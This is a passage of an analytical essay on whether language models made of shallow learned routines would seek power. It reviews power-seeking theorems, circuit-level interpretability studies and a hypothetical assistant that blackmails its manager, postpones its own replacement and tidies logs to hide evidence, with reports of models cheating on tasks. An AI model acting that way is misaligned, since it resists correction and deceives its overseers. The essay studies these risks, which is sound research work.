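| All of them after we relabel the outcomes, and some extra ones | At least as likely to choose more power as less |
| All of them after relabelling, with room to move from each in every direction | More likely than not to choose more power |

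Survival roughly fits the first description. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could usually also get by doing nothing. Most real choices are harder to classify because each option closes off something the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose.

We cannot tell which kind of power an agent will prefer without knowing whether it is easy or hard to please. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 to it and one worth 0, expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard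 to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about practically any outcome it likes. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than that. But if future AI systems have many rivals, and seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things they value, convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

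Tarsney's analysis assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which he acknowledges is a substantive assumption. Its defenders sometimes argue that choosing in any other way exposes an agent to guaranteed losses, so strong optimisation pressure would remove such behaviour. Tarsney doubts these arguments. He also says that a system indifferent between all outcomes has, in effect, no final goals and hardly seems to be an agent. A wholly lookup-like system is harder to classify because its choices need not follow any ranking of outcomes, even one that ranks them all equally. The results do not cover such a system, whether or not it counts as indifferent.

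The results are also of limited use for a system whose aims keep changing, because Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will stay the same. Future options are valuable to an agent mainly if it expects to use them for something it wants now. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example judges its prospects by its present rewards, but knows that after Friday a new instruction will send it to one of the three end states at random. Staying on is then worth the average of the three rewards instead of the highest. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions that favour staying on falls from 75% to 50%.

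A planner in this position might try to prevent the new instruction from arriving. Tarsney lists preserving one's final goals among the means that theorists have proposed as useful for almost any aim. But to respond this way, the planner must already have an aim that lasts long enough for it to protect, and must be able to see the instruction as a threat.

Such an aim does not have to be stored in the network. Tarsney observes that language models are not very agentic by themselves, but that developers can build them into larger systems in which a user writes down an objective, the model drafts a plan, and software carries out the plan and reports back. Rereading the objective at every step could keep the model working towards one result for weeks, even if on its own it would drift after a page of text. So if a bare model lacks lasting aims, we still know little about whether an agent built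 from it will have them. Rereading the objective does not guarantee, however, that each step is a good way of pursuing it, or that the model will recognise a threat to it.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad thinks the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit even if AI systems have coherent goals. His three main objections to the work of Turner and colleagues have different consequences for a system without a single goal.

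Thorstad first objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. They concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the paper only conjectures that agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. The objection is stronger for a system of routines. Such a system could avoid shutdown once with a single response, such as copying a file, but taking control from humanity would require very many responses that work together while people try to stop them. It is not clear what would coordinate those responses without a goal.

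Thorstad next objects that if counting options predicted behaviour, the danger would be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep. In our example, if Dreamland had ten states in which the assistant could settle and staying on still led to three, entering Dreamland would be optimal for 10/13 of reward draws, or about 77%. If we accept this result, we can make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. But if an intelligent agent would regard ten ways of counting sheep as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

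A defender of the theorem could answer that the outcomes other than shutdown differ in ways that agents are more likely to care about. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about what agents want, and the theorem was appealing because it needed so few such assumptions. The number of states has no direct influence on a system of routines. Its response to an offer of Dreamland would depend on whether the offer looked more like retirement or imprisonment.

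The objection I find most relevant to language models concerns the rearranged reward functions.

An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values may favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad gives the example of someone who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. This person does not lack the opposite values just by luck, because upbringing and moral learning do not assign values to outcomes at random, and neither does AI training. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

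If we stop counting rearrangements, we have to ask what training is likely to produce. Human text includes both gracious handovers and sabotage, so for a model that learned its routines from that text, the probability of resistance could be higher or lower than the three quarters in the example.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the critique, also raises what Thorstad calls the wise fool problem. Arguments for catastrophe often describe agents that are clever enough to overcome humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons against doing so. In the later paper, he supports this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined an AI system giving everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would consider doing this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

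The lookup view counts against Thorstad here. His reply works best if a model that understands why something is wrong will apply that understanding wherever it is relevant. But Russell published the example in 2019, so GPT-4o may well have learned from discussions of it, and a system relying on memorised answers would also get a familiar question right. A lookup-like system could be expert at breaking into servers and good at discussing ethics, yet not apply what it knows about ethics when an unusual task involves breaking into a server. It might also fail to connect the steps of a takeover, so uneven competence makes the wise fool more believable without making it more likely to succeed.

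### Which premises survive

If a system is lookup-like throughout, we can't infer Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. We can no longer expect the system to seek power just because power is useful, and figures such as the three quarters in the example do not apply. We might still expect it to seek power because of what it learned to imitate, but we would need evidence about its training. This substantially weakens the argument, which was supposed to work even when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals.

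If a system is only partly lookup-like, how much it weakens the argument depends on how long it can hold an aim. To resist Friday's changeover for instrumental reasons, the assistant needs an aim that lasts past Friday and some ability to choose actions because they serve that aim. It does not need to have had the same aim last week. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires much more, because the system, or many copies of it, would have to keep resisting until it won, as in Carlsmith's Disempowerment step.

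Carlsmith's Incentives step is also weaker if lookup-like systems can do most of the valuable work, since developers would then have less reason to build planners. But customers will often want a system that still gets the result they asked for when the usual method fails. This ability is close to being retargetable over outcomes, so developers face commercial pressure to build systems with the property that makes the theorem apply.

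Goal Realization is unaffected, as is the judgement that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Alignment Difficulty remains, but in a different form. Developers would still have to ensure that a system never seeks power in ways they did not intend, but they would have to look for dangerous responses scattered among its routines as well as for a mistaken objective that might explain them all.

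## Whether a collection of learned routines can seek power

If the danger lies in scattered responses, developers might be able to find and remove the bad ones without having to give the system the right objective. In *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (March 2026), the blogger niplav suggests that ordinary safety training may already work roughly like this. The argument depends on a particular picture of what is inside a language model.

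### niplav's circuits model

niplav pictures a model as an enormous collection of circuits that are shallow, share the same parameters and can pass their results to one another.

A shallow circuit performs few steps in sequence, although it may do many in parallel. niplav estimates the depth of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Each entry in the result of its matrix multiplications is a sum of 12,288 products. Adding the products in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes 14 rounds. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers contains several such multiplications, so one forward pass allows several thousand steps in sequence, far fewer than the billions of calculations it does in parallel.

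Circuits can share parameters because only a few circuits are active at once. The mathematical work niplav relies on shows that a network of width *d* can imitate certain circuits of width roughly *d*¹·⁵, so a network 10,000 numbers wide could imitate such circuits roughly a million wide. Sharing creates noise, which the network has to clean up between steps.

A model also needs some way to choose which circuits to use. Since a forward pass leaves little time for this, niplav infers that the choice depends on features of a problem that a network can recognise in parallel. The assistant might notice a deadline and an uncooperative supplier, and activate its routines for both without comparing where each would lead. niplav thinks struggling models often look like this from the outside, trying one strategy after another and less often using the details of a failure to work out a complicated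 new one.

### Why such a model might be safe

Many worries about alignment concern strong optimization. One way to measure the strength of a choice is in bits, where each bit halves the available possibilities. Picking one circuit out of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) takes about 50 bits, and niplav suggests that choosing a token adds about 10. A plan with 100 decisions and ten options for each is one of 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, so picking it takes about 332 bits. A system that can search that thoroughly may find an extreme plan that satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. A system that reuses familiar strategies will more often do something people have seen before and trained it to do properly. For this reason, niplav expects standard safety training to work better than theorists once feared.

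niplav also thinks the model explains how language models misbehave. When they blackmail somebody or cheat on a task, the act looks opportunistic. They don't hide it carefully afterwards, and it doesn't belong to a larger plan. On this view, the assistant might threaten its manager on Wednesday, get nowhere, and go back to the invoices. This description has an obvious weakness, which niplav mentions: a model that concealed its plans well would not be among the cases we know about. It also predates the larger incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026.

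niplav guesses that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough enough safety training could check nearly all of them, strengthening the good ones and weakening or deleting the rest. How well a model was aligned would then depend on how much computation its developers were willing to use. They might use too little, but the model would not be working against them.

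niplav calls the quadrillion figure extremely speculative, and has more serious doubts about chain of thought, concluding so far only that it makes the picture worse. Between "LLMs are agents" and "LLMs are stochastic parrots" (systems that merely recombine text they have seen), niplav leans 55% to 45% towards agents.

### Memory, heuristics and what simple parts can do

In the discussion of the essay, niplav compared chain of thought to a row of copies of one person. Each copy hears what the previous one said, thinks for about a second, and repeats it to the next with one word added. If each new word carries only about ten bits, it is hard to see how the row could search deeply for the best plan.

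Readers pointed out that this leaves out attention. If an early layer classifies the manager's email as a threat, later layers can use that classification at every subsequent word, even if the assistant never writes it down. In a network as wide as GPT-3, each layer produces 12,288 numbers at each position, or almost 200,000 bits at 16 bits per number, although a network could not use all of them reliably. But attention only passes information to later layers, so a conclusion reached in the last layer can get back to the first only as written text. A long deliberation therefore has to go through the text, which accumulates. At niplav's ten bits per token, a note of 1,000 tokens carries 10,000 bits, and the model can reread all of it.

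One reader objected that people also have small short-term memories and mostly rely on shallow heuristics. niplav suggested that people are agentic to the extent that they go beyond heuristics and apply general search. The reader replied that language-model agents also search this way, and that few people train their quick judgements to do more than follow patterns that worked before. Firefighters, for example, do not seem to weigh options in an emergency. The comparison at least shows that people can rely on heuristics for most decisions and still pursue a career for thirty years. But people carry memories, needs and a body from one decision to the next, while a model may carry nothing over from one conversation to the next.

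Another group of objections concerned what circuits can do together. Logic gates are about as simple as components can be, yet engineers can build any program from them, including a planner. *Against LLM reductionism* makes a related point about calling language models "just" lookup tables. The word "just" suggests that the models cannot generalise to new kinds of data, but this does not follow from the comparison.

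*Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, an earlier defence of a view like niplav's, accepts that any high-level behaviour could emerge from heuristics and admits that this makes the view hard to refute. Its readers discussed an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 did especially well with a shift of 13, which is common online, as we would expect if it had memorised that case. It also did better with small shifts than with large ones, which one reader took as evidence of step-by-step reasoning. The essay's author replied that the model might have heuristics for turning *a* into *b*, *b* into *c* and so on, and be able to chain only a limited number of them. Chaining heuristics in this way sounds very much like step-by-step reasoning.

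So we need to know what a system's heuristics do together, not just that it consists of heuristics. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* illustrates this with a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If we put the rat six steps away and it walks all six, its parts are working together towards an outcome, which the essay calls internal coherence. If it also gets round obstacles, it has behavioural flexibility. Neither property requires what the essay calls consequentialist planning, in which a system plans to bring about outcomes it prefers, and those preferences hold across contexts and extend beyond its present task.

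The essay predicts that training will make AI systems coherent and flexible in this sense, because users want help that still works when conditions change. It is much more doubtful that training will produce consequentialist planning, which it argues the standard takeover stories need. A collection of routines could therefore seek power for the length of a task. If the mail server refused the assistant's request to postpone the changeover, the assistant might try the code repository instead. But by Monday it could be helping to install its successor just as flexibly.

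### Checking the routines one at a time

niplav's hope of removing bad circuits depends on being able to judge them separately. One reader asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact to be aligned. Many circuits are useful for almost anything, so whether they cause harm depends on what the system combines them with.

For example, the assistant might have routines for looking up a schedule, finding out who can edit it, asking a colleague for temporary access, correcting an entry and tidying the log. An office worker might do any of these on an ordinary day. If the assistant applied them in that order to Friday's changeover, it could postpone its own replacement and remove the evidence.

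If there are 1,000 routines and a sequence can repeat them, there are 1,000*ᵏ* sequences of length *k*. The table shows how long it would take to check them all at a million sequences per second.

| Length of sequence | Number of sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | A thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁶ years |

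A thousand routines can form as many five-routine sequences as there are circuits in an entire model by niplav's upper guess, and real agents can take hundreds of steps.

niplav's upper guess may be much too high. *Block structured computation in superposition* uses a counting argument to limit how many circuits fit in a network. If different circuits need different parameter settings, a network can't hold more independent circuits than its parameters can specify. A circuit with ten layers, each connecting 100 numbers to 100 others, needs about 100,000 parameters, so a trillion-parameter model has room for only about ten million of them. That would make it much easier to check them individually, but ten million circuits still form 10³⁵ sequences of five.

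Circuits that share a network may also interfere with each other. *Circuits in superposition 2* describes a hand-built network in which signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. A trained model may handle this differently, but if it has the same problem, a circuit that works alone could fail when certain others are active. Finding the circuits to check may also be difficult. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes that a circuit should preserve the behaviour it is supposed to explain, that the behaviour should be localised there, and that the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. Deleting a circuit to remove bad behaviour is much less promising if that behaviour is spread over half the network.

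The figures in the table overstate the difficulty in some ways. Most sequences are nonsense that a model would never produce, and safety training usually scores whole responses or whole tasks, so it reaches the combinations that come up often. If a developer drew a million sequences at random and found no dangerous ones, the true rate would probably be below 3 in a million. Out of 10¹⁵ sequences, up to three billion could still be dangerous, but the model might never use any of them.

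Developers can also restrict the final action. A rule that stops the assistant from changing its own shutdown schedule blocks every sequence that ends in such a change. But developers have to think of the rule, and it would not stop the assistant from persuading a colleague to change the schedule or from delaying work that had to be finished before the changeover.

### Whether training would favour power-seeking routines

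Power-seeking might arise from routines that are harmless alone, or training might favour routines that seek power by themselves. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objection that advanced AI might be governed by competing heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and might not maximise anything.

The objection draws on model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions earn reward in which states. The reward changes the system's parameters but need not become the system's goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this account of training leaves open how the trained system chooses its actions. A network could learn to plan internally because planning helped it earn reward. They expect this to happen because planning is more flexible than context-dependent heuristics.

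This reply is strong for the systems they have in mind, which surpass people in virtually every cognitive ability, including planning. It is less informative about a system that does most office work well but plans badly. Their second reply covers that case: heuristics may be dangerous even without planning. Training selects heuristics for their usefulness, and useful ones may include ways of gaining power. They cite Turner and colleagues' result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions applies here too, so we need to look at what ordinary training tasks reward.

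Take a routine for obtaining extra access whenever a task stalls. If 10% of training tasks stall for lack of access, and the routine rescues half of them, it raises the success rate by five percentage points. A scorer that looks only at the finished work will strengthen it. Now let the scorer notice the routine in a fraction *q* of the stalled tasks and deduct as much as a finished task earns. The average gain from using the routine on a stalled task is then

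0.5 − *q*,

so the penalty outweighs the benefit only if the scorer catches the routine more than half the time. A larger penalty would lower this threshold. niplav notes that current models do exploit flaws in how developers score them, though developers have reduced this to a level that customers accept.

Other tasks would favour other routines. Negotiations reward finding out what the other side fears, while influence hardly helps with short factual questions. A training attempt usually ends without being interrupted, so training doesn't reinforce resistance to shutdown unless interruptions happen during the attempt and reduce the reward. Scoring interrupted work as a failure would favour resistance, while giving full reward for stopping when asked would discourage it.

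So training on ordinary tasks plausibly favours routines for gaining access and leverage on a small scale. It gives much less reason to expect a routine for self-preservation, and almost none to expect one for taking over a country. The remaining danger is that a model might treat Friday's changeover as another stalled task and respond with whatever got such tasks moving in training.

Longer training tasks could make a collection of learned routines more likely to seek power. One reader of niplav's essay suggested that natural selection produced general abilities because it acts on an animal's whole lifetime, whereas neural-network training adjusts parameters to improve performance on individual examples and so favours narrower fixes. Scoring a model only on the result of a week's work would make training slightly more like natural selection. niplav thinks reinforcement learning already makes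 circuits work together better. In niplav's informal tests, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 with only pretraining switched between kinds of text about every 20 tokens, and models with further training did this much less. These tests are weak evidence, because the text also depends strongly on how the software picks tokens, and another reader thought pretraining alone should produce circuits that fit together.

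Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also compare AI systems with people, many of whom would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do it securely. For some of them, this might come from learned heuristics that associate power over others with getting what they want. But people spend decades competing for jobs, partners and status, and they keep what they win. An assistant in training normally keeps nothing from one task to the next except changes to its parameters. We should expect such training to select less strongly for a general desire for power, unless developers train systems to compete with each other over long periods.

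The two philosophers concede that systems without a single coherent goal may be less prone to extreme power-seeking, though they want this tested in complex environments. They also list research on AI that follows heuristics rather than planning as a possible way to reduce the risk of a takeover without making misuse more likely.

### The imitation argument

Reward is not the only possible source of power-seeking routines. A model could have learned them from human text before anybody rewarded it for completing a task. The argument for this has four premises:

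1. Human text contains many accounts of people who face dismissal or a rival and respond by gathering information, finding allies, hiding what they are doing or making threats.
2. Training a model to predict such text gives it some tendency to continue in the same way when its input resembles the beginning of one of these accounts.
3. Later training does not remove the tendency in every situation the model will meet.
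4. When software carries out what the model writes, writing the response amounts to performing it.

If these claims are true, and the right kind of situation arises often enough, a model will sometimes act to keep its position. It could do so without having that aim, though it may have it.

The third premise is the most open to doubt, because developers work hard to train models to be cooperative. Researchers can test it by changing the training text or the later training and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

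Stories often describe what a character does when the first threat fails, so an assistant that imitates power-seeking may continue after one attempt. Once it has written that it must prevent the changeover, it may keep acting on that sentence for as long as it can read it, much as an agent does when software keeps showing it a written objective. It would still be less likely than a planner to hurry through the supplier contract from the earlier example, because it would have no story to imitate.

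One counterargument is that human text also records restraint, such as people training their replacements, following instructions they dislike, and leaving quietly. Novels and newspapers overrepresent sabotage because uneventful handovers make poor stories, but ordinary correspondence and workplace manuals counteract this bias. Human text also describes people who give up when caught, so a model that has learned how blackmailers begin may also have learned how they back down.

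A model's response depends less on the overall balance of accounts of replacement in its training data than on which accounts the input resembles. Suppose 1% of the relevant accounts lead to blackmail. The assistant then reads an email that reveals an affair, a detail 50 times as common in the accounts with blackmail as in the others. The odds of blackmail rise from 1:99 to 50:99, and a model that continued the text in proportion to those odds would write a threat about 34% of the time. Developers' later training should lower this figure, and so would routine details in the email. But a model can be harmless in nearly every handover and still respond badly to one whose details are typical of the accounts with blackmail.

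*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that a language model's genuine values should be predictable from its training data. If so, developers could look for troubling patterns in the data and add examples of better conduct. But if the data contained both sabotage and gracious handovers, they would also have to predict which details lead the model to which response. In a deployed system, those details come from users, colleagues and whatever the assistant reads.

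### Whether reflection would make a system more coherent

These tendencies will sometimes conflict in a model that has all of them. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes an ant with a parasite that makes it climb a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it. The ant also looks for food and mates, so its behaviour serves incompatible ends. Unlike an ant, a language model can write about such a conflict and reason about what to do. If it resolved the conflict by adopting a single broad aim, the original power-seeking argument could apply to it, even though it began as a collection of routines.

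*Value systematization* describes one way this might happen, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. The essay presents this as the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would give it a reason to take control. For example, the assistant might have learned separately to finish tasks, keep customers happy and prevent data loss. If it came to see all three as ways of keeping the company running, it would have an aim that extended beyond Friday. It might also conclude that a new, untested assistant threatened that aim.

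Long tasks give a system practical reasons to reflect. An agent that has finished collecting product reviews needs to remember why it was collecting them, or it may do the wrong thing next. The habit of asking what a step is for could lead it to ask what the user's instruction is for, and why it follows instructions at all. An agent with several open-ended goals also has to decide how to divide its time between them. While deciding, it may consider imaginary situations far from anything in its training, such as what it would do if it ran the company.

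A system made up of learned routines might not want to become coherent. People often deal with conflicting values by following whichever feels stronger at the time. Many would refuse a pill that made them maximise one simple goal, because they would lose other things they care about. A system whose values vary by context might refuse such a change for the same reason. Even people who say they have reduced ethics to one principle often seem to defend it in words while the rest of their mind works as before. Since 2023, some researchers have also argued that smarter agents tend to be less coherent.

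A coherent system would not necessarily have a dangerous aim either. The assistant might decide that its habits were ways of doing what its developers intended, and that they intended it to stop on Friday. A model with strong training in helpfulness and honesty has a reason to interpret its habits this way, although reasoning about unfamiliar cases could lead it to a different conclusion.

An AI system may also reach a conclusion about its goals without acting on it. In most current systems, a conversation does not change the model's parameters. If the assistant concludes on Tuesday that it exists to keep the company running, that conclusion can affect its routines on Wednesday only if it is still in the text the model reads. Even then, a routine for writing handover notes may respond to the manager's email as it always has.

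Memory files and later training on the model's own output would make such a conclusion more durable. A developer could also make it more durable by putting the model in a loop that compares every proposed action with a written goal. A system with no goal of becoming coherent could still build a more coherent one if it were able to and someone asked. People have inconsistent values, and some of them are trying to build AI systems that pursue goals more consistently than they do.

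## Evidence from inside networks: stored routines or planning

Unlike Block's imagined machine, a trained network can be inspected. Researchers can record every number it computes while it runs, change some of them and run it again. The work is slow because there are billions of unlabeled numbers. But researchers can sometimes learn whether a particular decision depended on a representation of the future, which they cannot learn from outputs alone.

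### Reading a state and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as a word the model will write later in the sentence. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about that word.

A network's activations may contain information that the network does not use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, although producing them requires no planning. The same problem would arise with the assistant facing Friday's changeover. A probe of the assistant's activations might detect that it will be out of service on Saturday. That would show that the assistant had processed the email,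 but not that this information influenced its reply.

A powerful probe can also compute something that the network never computes, using information that the network represents. Researchers reduce this risk by keeping probes simple. They also train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters to measure how much the probe can compute by itself.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and watch the output. They can set a component's activations to zero or to an average value (ablation), add numbers that push the network in a chosen direction (steering), or copy in activations from a run on a slightly different input (activation patching). Suppose the assistant hurries the supplier contract when the changeover can go ahead only if the contract is unsigned, and delays it when the changeover can go ahead only if the contract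 is signed. If researchers copy one component's activations from the second case into the first and the assistant then delays the contract, that component must have carried information the decision depended on. A probe can't support this conclusion because it doesn't change the network's computation.

Interventions have their own weaknesses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) notes that patching may miss effects spread over several components, so finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none. A large change can also put a network into a state it would never reach on its own, and we learn little from the garbled output that follows.

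### Arithmetic from a collection of heuristics

You can't tell from a correct answer to an arithmetic problem whether a model remembered it or worked it out. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters to see how they complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without a chain of thought.

To find the circuit responsible, the researchers patched in activations from other problems, such as 21 + 17, and noted which components moved the model towards the wrong answer. They then replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic problems. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, the circuit alone preserved 96% of performance, measured by the correct answer's score on problems the full model gets right.

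About 200 neurons in each of the later layers did most of the computation, and most of them followed a simple rule. One responded to subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 by raising the scores of numbers in that range. Such rules could combine to give an exact answer. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers between 140 and 165, and a third raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158 would have its score raised by all three.

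Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of unrelated neurons.

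They call this mechanism a bag of heuristics. Each rule covers many problems, so it isn't a stored table, but it isn't the method children learn at school either. It also fails in a way that would be hard to foresee. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. In Pythia-6.9B, which has saved versions from during training, the heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

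This is good evidence for something like niplav's picture of many small circuits, at least in arithmetic. It shows that heuristics can produce competence even where a general method exists. These models read each number up to some limit as a single token, and the researchers acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. The larger limitation is that arithmetic involves no choice between actions, so we need a different task to find out whether networks learn to look ahead.

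### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess rewards looking ahead more than most tasks a network might learn. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network, which suggests moves, with a separate program that searches through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It chooses a move in a single forward pass, so any looking ahead must happen within that pass. Even without the search program, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

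The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count both sides' moves, so the rook's move is the third.

The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test whether h4 matters to the decision to move the knight. They made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, and then patched one square at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, which for a move with probability *p* are

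ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

In layer 10, patching the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to only 37%.

They also found that one attention head, a component that carries information between squares, often passed information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting just one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network.

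So the network's first move depended causally on its representation of a later move. Jenner and colleagues did not show that the network compared different lines of play, and they deliberately chose positions where looking ahead was likely to help.

Cruz extended the work to longer puzzles and to 609 positions with two roughly equal ways to continue. A probe could extract a little information about the seventh move. In the two-option positions, patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. This is closer to planning as defined here, because what would follow from one option affects whether the network chooses the other.

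The look-ahead was also very uneven. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered a lot when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but much less in other positions. The first and second moves landed on the same square in 83% of their selected puzzles but only 47% of the original ones, so their averages mostly describe sacrifices. The head seemed to respond to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred at the start of a sequence of moves or two moves later. Cruz concludes that the results cannot show whether the network truly plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

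Perhaps the network uses both stored routines and planning. An attention head that recognises a pattern and passes back information about a future move is a reusable routine, and it also performs a step of looking ahead. The network's 15 layers were evidently enough to take account of several future moves in some positions, although niplav argued that one forward pass leaves little time for search.

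### When habit overrides look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela often favours the winning move at an intermediate layer but plays a different one. They converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. Generally, the later it stopped, the better it played. Using filters like Jenner and colleagues', they collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network dropped the winning move, which they call forgotten puzzles, along with 23,601 that it solved.

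They then repeated the earlier tests to see whether look-ahead had failed. It seemed to be working much as before. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the final layers increasingly favoured cautious play, such as protecting the king. Winning required a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

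To test whether caution was responsible, the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

The evidence that habit was the cause is good but incomplete. With steering, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than recover solutions the network had already found. The causal tests cover only one network and do not explain exactly how the cautious preference works.

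Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training had rewarded the cautious moves. The network learns to imitate the results of a search program, so they ran that program on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the program gave the winning move 93% of the weight. Training would therefore have favoured the winning move if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. Caution worked in ordinary games, and the network carried it over to these positions, where it was a mistake.

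A network can therefore contain planning and still act on habit. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. These results bear on the converse, since a network capable of look-ahead may not use it to choose its actions. Habitual behaviour therefore does not show that a network is unable to plan.

The assistant might likewise represent that copying itself would keep it in service, but write its handover notes anyway because training had made that response dominant. Its developers would see only the good behaviour. How reassuring that is depends on how firmly the habit holds, and steering Leela along a single direction overturned its habit in most of the forgotten puzzles. However, researchers chose that direction deliberately, and nothing here shows that an unusual email would have a similar effect. Habit can also do harm. For example, a model might represent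 that a command will delete a customer database but issue it anyway because that command usually comes next.

### Planning a few words ahead

Planning is harder to look for in ordinary text, which rarely has one correct continuation, but rhyme narrows the possibilities. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's next line ended with "like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked at the model's features, which are patterns of activations that usually correspond to one word or idea, and found that those for "rabbit" were active before it had written any of that line. When they suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

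Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. They count a model as planning for a later token if it has a feature that promotes that token, and if suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes something in between and removes the later token from the output. If the feature has an effect only immediately before the later token, they count the model as improvising.

They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so it had improvised. They also tried 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. By their criteria, it planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the other 36 fitted neither label.

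In one programming task, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active well before the model wrote the number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early, left out the instruction about which item to sort by, and failed the task.

A version of Gemma not trained to follow instructions solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one of its failures, features for a correct and an incorrect formula were both active, and suppressing the incorrect one produced the right answer. This suggests that pretraining had already taught the model some planning, which later training improved. There were few tasks, though, and the researchers picked ones that the instruction-trained model could solve, which biases the comparison in its favour.

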